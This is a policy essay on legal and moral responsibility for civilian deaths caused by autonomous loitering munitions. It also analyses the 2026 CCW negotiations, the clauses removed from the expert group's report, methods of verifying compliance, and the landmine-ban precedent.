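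Under the broader version, the lorry driver's family would need to show only that the munition killed a civilian and which state launched it, not what went wrong inside it. Having to pay compensation would also give the state a reason to fix the crane problem. Critics can reasonably object that a rich state might just pay and carry on as before, and that states are unlikely to accept open-ended claims from enemy territory. The first objection is a reason to keep criminal penalties alongside compensation. The second is harder to answer, because the states that would pay the most are also the ones whose consent matters most.

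### One lorry, four causes

The same wreck on the same road can have very different explanations. The table assumes that only one thing went wrong in each case.

| Cause | Who answers | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer concealed a test failure | Engineers and managers who hid it; the company; the state for reparation | Raw trial results, internal messages and the report that officials received |
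| The commander set too wide an area | The commander, and staff who withheld or ignored the traffic count; the state | The order, the traffic count and test results on the commander's desk, and the loaded settings |
| The operator ignored an alert | The operator, if there was time to act; the commander, if this was a known habit; the state | The picture as displayed, the time of each alert and command, and the link delay |
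| Nobody could have foreseen the error | Nobody is to blame; the state should compensate the family | Complete tests, inspection reports and a search for earlier incidents |

In the first case, the commander, and perhaps the legal reviewer, relied on a report that seemed sound. They would share the blame only if they had reason to doubt it, for example because it gave no separate results for crane lorries. A second strike on a crane lorry would be harder to excuse, because the first should have prompted someone to ask about them.

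The second case could be closer to a war crime than it seems. In the earlier example of a large search area, the munitions examine 400 lorries and mistake 1% of them for launchers. With enough munitions and no cap on attacks, the chance of hitting at least one lorry is about 98%. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who knew those figures was practically certain that the attack would hit civilians, even without knowing which ones. The defence would answer that the commander aimed only at launchers and made no civilian the object of attack. No court has settled the point. In the smaller area, with 40 lorries, the chance is about one in three, so the commander would be reckless at most.

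Commanders have an incentive not to ask for a weapon's error rate, because knowing it may make it possible to convict them, and if they don't ask they can plead ignorance. Armed forces should therefore make it an offence under their own rules to launch without reading the test results and traffic count. They should also record that the commander received both.

Whether the operator is responsible for ignoring the alert depends on how much time there was to act on it. If the munition circled for half a minute and the screen clearly showed a crane, the operator had a duty to stop the attack. If no stop command could have arrived in time, as in the earlier twelve-second example, a court should not convict the operator for failing to send one. Whoever designed or approved a veto that could not work in time then has to answer for it.

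For the fourth case, suppose a flaw in one sensor chip made a lorry look like a launcher, after thousands of proper trials and inspections had found nothing. Compensation may still be due even though nobody deserves blame. Simpson and Müller make this point about a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. Its maker may be justified in selling it and still owe those patients something. The maker of the munition might likewise be liable for a manufacturing defect it could not have detected, unless the rules on combat blocked the claim.

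Investigators should leave the fourth explanation, that the failure was unforeseeable, until last because it suits everyone involved. A failure should count as unforeseeable only if a competent tester would not have thought of the problem. Never having included a crane lorry in the test programme doesn't meet that standard. If the army keeps using the same batch of chips after one death, the next is foreseeable and the explanation no longer applies.

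Real incidents usually combine several of these causes. The developer may mention the crane problem on page 90 of a report, the staff may leave it out of their summary, and the operator may get a poor picture. Bo quotes the lawyer Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how this already happens in ordinary air strikes. The analyst blames the commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander blames the intelligence, and all of them can persuade themselves that the deaths were someone else's fault. An inquiry should assess each decision separately rather than divide a fixed amount of blame, because one person's serious negligence doesn't become minor when others were negligent too.

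### Moral crumple zones

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the system and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish found that as control of aircraft shifted to automation, responsibility stayed with the pilot, so the nearest human took the blame when supposedly foolproof technology failed.

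A fatal 2018 crash in Arizona shows both the danger and the limits of the idea. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit a pedestrian. Bo notes in *Are Programmers in or out of Control* that federal investigators found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But Vasquez had allegedly been streaming television on a phone at the time, and an operator who neglects a badly designed system can still be at fault.

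The loitering munition's operator could easily end up in the same position. The operator's name is on the log and the button was within reach, but the log may not show that the screen displayed only a match score, that two other munitions were diving at the same time, or that managers had cut the training course to meet a delivery date. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had to compensate for software errors that others already knew about. Some researchers call the resulting mistakes "forced errors", because the system's earlier faults made them inevitable.

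In the substitution test, aviation safety specialists ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same thing. To apply this test to the munition, investigators could replay the incident to twenty trained operators who don't know the outcome, giving them the same picture, workload and time to decide. If eighteen also let the dive continue, blaming the original operator would be unfair and would leave the fault uncorrected. If eighteen stop it, the original operator has more to explain, though investigators should still ask about fatigue and orders.

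People can also be too quick to blame the commander. Bo observes that many people treat the commander's responsibility as the solution to every responsibility gap. This can help a company that hid its test results avoid blame. The tracing condition for meaningful control helps here because it requires a suitable person to have understood the weapon and accepted responsibility before the attack. Choosing someone afterwards because they were nearest or most senior does not meet this condition.

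### Investigating without a precedent

In May 2025 Bo wrote that no one had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems. Courts had therefore not decided whether an operator's failure to stop a munition is a war crime, or how far a developer's liability reaches. The Iran Air case is related, but the crew had decided to fire and the judges never ruled on whether Aegis was defective. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that no one disputes that people must remain responsible, but that the policy debate has paid little attention to how this would work in practice.

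Kevin Jon Heller, the lawyer Bo was replying to, thinks the worry is overstated. He argues that soldiers who honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank also escape punishment, so autonomous weapons create a problem only if they enlarge the existing gap. Bo answers that the existing gap isn't inevitable, and that more layers of people and software will make it harder to find out who was at fault. Heller is right that it would be odd to demand a conviction for every mistaken strike by a machine when soldiers go unpunished for similar mistakes. But investigators can question soldiers about what they saw, while with a munition they depend on whatever the army and the developer have kept.

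As soon as anyone reports a possible civilian death, the army should preserve the mission logs and other records, the reconnaissance footage and an exact copy of the software. Developers may retrain a classifier every few weeks, so the version used in the strike on the lorry could soon be gone. The army should also order the developer to keep its training data and test results.

With that copy and the munition's last transmitted pictures, engineers can repeat the match. They can also edit the crane out of the picture and run it again. If the score falls below the attack threshold, the crane probably caused the mistake, even though nobody can read the reason in the classifier's millions of parameters. Running the same pictures through the version that officials approved would show whether a later update introduced the fault. These tests can't establish what the commander or the developer knew.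 Investigators have to learn that from messages, briefings and witnesses.

Neither the unit that launched the munition nor the company that sold it should conduct the investigation. Investigators need security clearance, technical help from people independent of both, and the power to demand documents from the company. They also need to interview people where the strike happened. In the Kabul case, the Pentagon at first defended the strike and admitted its mistake only after journalists had traced the driver's movements that day through security camera footage and interviews with his colleagues and family.

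## How states agree on limits and hold each other to them

An army that investigates a strike answers to its own government and courts. Other governments can hold it to a shared limit only if states have agreed on one, and no treaty yet sets limits specific to autonomous weapons. States have negotiated such limits mainly in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a single government can block an agreement.

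States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework for separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the newest protocol dates from 2003. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, which means that the chair proposes a text and adopts it if no party objects.

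A state that doesn't object may still disagree. On 4 September 2026, a few hours before the expert group adopted its report, Turkey announced that it would join the consensus. It added that, in its view, every "must" in the text restated duties that states already had, and the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The chair then suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets talks run past their deadline.

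Some states obstruct the talks before anyone discusses weapons. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports on CCW meetings, describes delegations refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, blocking observers and insisting on informal sessions. Treaty supporters have also used the veto, rejecting an American-backed protocol on cluster munitions in 2011 because it would have allowed weapons that many of them had already banned in a separate treaty.

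### What the negotiators removed

The expert group met formally for 30 days over three years to work on a text that its chair kept revising. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compared the draft of 5 June 2026 with the adopted report and found that many safeguards had disappeared. The table also includes the December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS.

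| Clause | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Absent | Present | Absent |
| No use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack | Present | Present | Absent |
| No making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Present, with an exception for training and countermeasures | Present | Absent |
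| Limit on the number of attacks | Present, among several limits | Present | Absent |
| No major change to mission settings without a person | Present | Present | Absent, though a trace may remain |
| Legal review of significant modifications | Present | Present | Absent |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Present | Present | Absent |
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |

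Delegates' statements a week later, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, confirmed most of these deletions. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Norway and Ireland regretted that predictability and traceability had been dropped, and Brazil and the ICRC regretted the loss of the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects. France listed reviews of modified weapons and limits on changing mission parameters among the missing elements, and Ireland, Panama and Cuba mentioned ethics.

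The evidence for the other deletions is thinner. According to the United Nations transcript, Denmark welcomed the removal of the cap on attacks from the chair's text during the last week of talks, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it back. Only Hankyoreh 21 reports that the clause on making and transferring weapons was removed. Some weaker wording of the lock on mission settings may have survived, since Turkey said just before the adoption that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised.

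Brazil also said, wrongly, that every earlier draft had included reliability, predictability and traceability. The December draft asked only that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations, with the help of testing and training. On this point the negotiators ended up roughly where they had been nine months earlier, but the other deletions left the text weaker than the December draft.

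The report still affirms that IHL applies, calls for legal reviews of new weapons and steps against bias, and rules out transferring responsibility to a machine. The ICRC objects that the report recalls general principles without turning them into guidance for people who build and use these weapons. A state could send out the loitering munitions with no cap on attacks, retrain their classifier without a new review, and stay within the agreed elements as long as it complied with existing law.

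### The objections to the deleted clauses

The United States called the ban on unpredictable effects redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Israel argued that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable estimate of harm from the information they have, not to foresee what a weapon will do. Austria replied that the clause had long stood without objection and fully reflected existing law.

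The clause applied to weapons whose effects people could not anticipate as the law requires. Israel is right that an unexpected result does not make an attack unlawful, but a commander who has no idea what might trigger a munition can't make the reasonable estimate that Israel accepts. The American argument is harder to dismiss, since drafters often worry that restating a rule in different words will suggest a new one. But developers would have learned more from a redundant clause than from a general reminder to obey the law.

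Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. Pakistan had the stronger argument because the draft required only adequate predictability, though it gave no figure for what was adequate.

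Israel and Belgium criticized the requirement that a human approve any change to mission settings, but for opposite reasons. Israel said that software might lawfully update itself within limits set beforehand, with no person involved at the time. Belgium thought the requirement was too loose because it let any human approve a change, including a manufacturer's employee who knew nothing about the operation.

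Norway conceded that "scale of operation" already covered the number of attacks, but wanted a cap on that number spelled out as practical guidance. China wanted to remove more detail than the chair did. It considered limits on duration and area too restrictive and proposed keeping only the limit on types of target.

### Why the words changed places

One of the sharpest disputes of the final week was over the order of the words in "human judgement and control". Israel feared that this phrase would suggest a duty to keep controlling the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom said that armed forces control their weapons in many ways, not all of them human, but that the legal judgement must stay with a person. Australia also supported changing the order.

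Pakistan pointed out that in "control and human judgement" the word "human" describes only the judgement, so a government might claim that a machine was controlling itself. It also thought judgement should come first, because people have to decide what the law requires before they can make a weapon comply. Sri Lanka worried that prosecutors would find it harder to hold a commander responsible if control became a technical matter. Belgium considered the old phrase a compromise already, since it had originally asked for "meaningful human control".

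States did not divide along their usual alliances. China wanted the original order, arguing that judgement is part of human control, while Japan, which often calls for stronger rules, supported the reversal. Norway was reluctant but said it could accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance.

Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout an autonomous weapon's operation. Singapore replied that air defence allows only seconds, too few for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous weapon's own software might still abort an attack after a person no longer could.

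Norway read the Irish proposal more narrowly, to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. On this reading, munitions that nobody can recall could be used for the twenty-minute search of the empty valley but not for the six-hour search of busy roads, because changing traffic calls for new judgements.

Pakistan added that a commander's care before launch does not replace the ability to act on a judgement afterwards. According to Italy, the adopted text lets people exercise control "directly or indirectly", which could cover both versions of the mission. Changing the word order would not settle which version is acceptable.

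### What the main governments want

The United States wants the group to explain in more detail how existing law applies. It also wants subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In the last expert session it said that a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm are always necessary. It also objected that a clause saying people "can" limit a weapon's effects was too weak. But it wanted duties to intervene or deactivate to apply only where feasible, and according to Løvold it prefers voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

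Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. It says these weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. China supports developing rules within the CCW under a mandate that every party can accept. It is more willing than Russia to discuss new rules, but the deletions it suggested would have left them with little detail.

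European governments disagree about how fast to go. Austria and Ireland wanted to start negotiating a protocol at once. Norway and Switzerland also aimed for binding rules but wanted to combine them with guidelines or political commitments. France could support a negotiating mandate and would accept whatever could win consensus. Germany asked for a "meaningful instrument" and the United Kingdom for a way forward with broad support.

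Turkey still opposes treating the work as a step towards a treaty. India warned against stigmatising new technology and wanted more time for discussion, including on how states apply the agreed elements at home. Singapore accepted that many consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but said a premature one would not meet that standard if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the growth of the group seeking a treaty from a joint statement that Brazil read for 42 countries in September 2025. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Some of these governments are impatient with further discussion. Panama suggested cutting the expert group's meetings to five days at most if it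 received another mandate only for discussion.

The International Committee of the Red Cross says international humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It wants negotiators to add bans on anti-personnel and unpredictable autonomous weapons while they draft a protocol, rather than wait until everyone agrees on them. In September its delegate told the meeting that the expert group's old mandate was over.

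### Two more years

There were two proposals before the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

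On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The result put political pressure on these five states but did not bind the CCW, where any of them that is a party could still block a decision. Support for an "instrument" is also weaker than support for a treaty, because an instrument can be voluntary. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported fewer states in favour of a binding instrument than had voted for the resolution.

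The conference ran over into Saturday 21 November and ended with a compromise. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) says that the expert group is to recommend whether the text should be binding. The Associated Press report gives no dates for the 2027 meetings and does not say whether the compromise includes Schialer's 15 days a year.

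A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says that Russian opposition weakened the outcome and that the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. The headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition.

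The compromise is better than a mandate only to discuss, because the group now has to produce a text by a fixed date. But delegates will be drafting that text without knowing whether it will be binding. A government that fears a treaty has good reason to weaken each clause in case it later becomes law, and it can still refuse to make the final text binding. Treaty supporters may then end up with only guidelines, after giving up detail to win consensus.

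### What other states could detect

A treaty requiring a person to approve every strike by a loitering munition would be hard to verify by inspection. An inspector who opened the munition would find a camera, a processor and a warhead, and the same parts can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it. The army could also show the inspector a compliant program and load another later that day. Chemical weapons inspectors can at least take a sample, and a banned chemical does not become a permitted one after they leave.

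A program's digital fingerprint would help a little. This is a short string of characters calculated from the software, and even a tiny change to the software almost certainly changes the string. An army could deposit the fingerprint with a neutral body without revealing the program. After a suspicious strike, investigators could check whether the program the army hands over matches the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had changed that program since the deposit, but not that it was the one in the munition. Showing that would require a tamper-resistant chip that signs a record of the software the munition is running, and other states would have to trust the chip.

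Getting access to the program may be harder than designing the check. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record on 4 September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Sharing only a fingerprint would stay within that limit, but an inquiry that needs to run the classifier would exceed it.

Observers can sometimes infer from an attack that a munition selected its own target. If the defenders have jammed every radio link and a munition then hits a vehicle that arrived after the jamming began, its operator probably did not pick that vehicle. The inference fails if the jamming had gaps, or if the operator controlled the munition through a fibre-optic cable, as with many drones in Ukraine. A hit on a vehicle that was already present when the jamming began is much weaker evidence, because the operator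 may have marked it earlier.

Five other ways of checking compliance don't depend on an inspector finding autonomy in a warehouse.

| Measure | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of weapons and policies | Contradictions with sales brochures, exercises or later use | Secret weapons and modes that nobody declares |
| Shared test methods | A high error rate in the version submitted | A different version on the battlefield |
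| Export controls | A suspicious buyer, shipment or stated use | Home-made weapons, civilian parts and later software updates |
| Domestic criminal law | Concealed test results, illegal sales and false records | Whatever the government prefers not to investigate |
| Incident inquiries | How one weapon behaved in one attack | Attacks that nobody reports, and missing logs |

Declarations are easy to make, and the voluntary exchanges that the United States and India favour could be a start. They are most useful if they contain claims that someone could later disprove. It is almost impossible to check whether an army "maintains human control", but if the army states that its munitions never search for longer than thirty minutes, a single strike after forty minutes of searching would disprove the claim.

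Shared test methods would help states that want to comply, but would not restrain a government that intended to cheat. Several governments could agree to include crane lorries in their trials and to report errors in the same way, so that a buyer could compare two munitions.

Export controls apply to companies as well as armies, and licensing is one of the few points at which outsiders can see a weapon before anyone uses it. About 40 states coordinate their lists of sensitive goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary body, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. China, a major drone exporter, is not a member. A licensing officer could refuse to let a munition with an autonomous mode go to a government known for attacking civilians. But a seller that removed the mode to get a licence might restore it later with a download. The December draft's clause on transfers,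 since deleted, would have given exporters a common reason to refuse sales.

Criminal investigators can seize a developer's messages and question its engineers under penalty for lying, powers that foreign inspectors usually lack. The CCW's amended mines protocol already requires its member states to punish people who deliberately kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. But a government that ordered the breach is unlikely to prosecute it.

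An inquiry after an attack comes closest to establishing what the weapon did. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which Additional Protocol I created, can investigate serious violations, but only with the consent of the states involved. In 2017 it led an investigation in eastern Ukraine after an explosion killed a paramedic working with an international monitoring mission. Russia withdrew its general acceptance of the commission's authority two years later. Without a government's help, investigators can still examine wreckage and interview witnesses, but they may never obtain the weapon settings that would show who chose the target.

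No combination of these measures would let one state confirm in peacetime that another's munitions will stay within a limit in war. This is a serious objection to a treaty whose members would be in danger if an enemy cheated, but less so to rules that an army has its own reasons to follow, such as keeping logs and testing against civilian vehicles. Most rules on the conduct of war also lack inspectors. Nobody verifies in advance that a commander will judge proportionality honestly, but the rule still affects training, planning and what allies will tolerate.

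### A treaty without the military powers

Landmines are the obvious precedent because states tried both approaches. The mine rules that CCW states adopted by consensus in 1996 disappointed many governments, so Canada invited them to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW. In December 1997, 122 states signed it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the ban, but all five are bound by the weaker CCW protocol.

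The ban led its members to destroy more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and most producers stopped making them. It also had some influence on non-members, since the United States never joined but used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades. Russia is bound by the weaker protocol, but this has not stopped it from laying mines across large parts of Ukraine.

The recent withdrawals are the best evidence for sceptics. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the mine ban between December 2025 and February 2026. They argued that they needed every means of defence against a neighbour that had never accepted the ban. A state cannot complete its withdrawal during a war under the treaty, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, though the treaty has no provision for that either. In 2024, the United States had agreed to supply Ukraine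 with anti-personnel mines.

These departures show that a ban may not hold when its members feel directly threatened by a state outside it. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably come under strain sooner, because armies now expect drones that can work through jamming to be central to their defence, whereas by 1997 many generals thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines. A frontline state might never join a treaty that prohibited such weapons altogether.

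Estonia might join a treaty that only limited search time, required records or banned targeting people. It could still destroy tanks under such a treaty, so it would find the treaty easier to accept than a ban on every autonomous munition and would have less reason to leave when a war seemed near. Broader bans depend more on hostile neighbours joining too.

Supporters can negotiate outside the CCW without its approval. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales. That treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Within the CCW, Panama has suggested exploring Article 8, which lets a majority of parties call a conference to consider a new protocol, though that conference might well work by consensus too.

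The 163 votes in October suggest that a separate negotiation would attract many governments. But the resolution called for talks in the CCW, so the vote does not show how many would join a treaty that the United States and Russia rejected. South Africa, which wants binding rules, has warned against moving the issue out of the CCW, and South Korea and India fear competing sets of rules. A separate treaty could reduce the pressure on the major powers if its supporters lost interest in the CCW.

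A weaker text that includes those powers is worth having if it changes what they do. The September report achieves little by that standard, because much of what remains in it was already law and most of the text that was cut was specific. A voluntary guideline that led the American and Chinese armies to record every match and test every retrained classifier would protect more lorry drivers than a binding requirement to obey IHL.

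Treaty supporters therefore have good reason to spend the next two years restoring the detailed clauses, even if some begin as guidelines. They should not give up those clauses just to get the word "binding" into the text. If the CCW talks produce neither detailed rules nor legally binding ones by 2028, the case for a separate, narrow treaty will be much stronger than the case for another extension. Such a treaty would not restrain an army that refused to join, but it could bind suppliers, transit countries and allies whose parts, software and bases that army may need.
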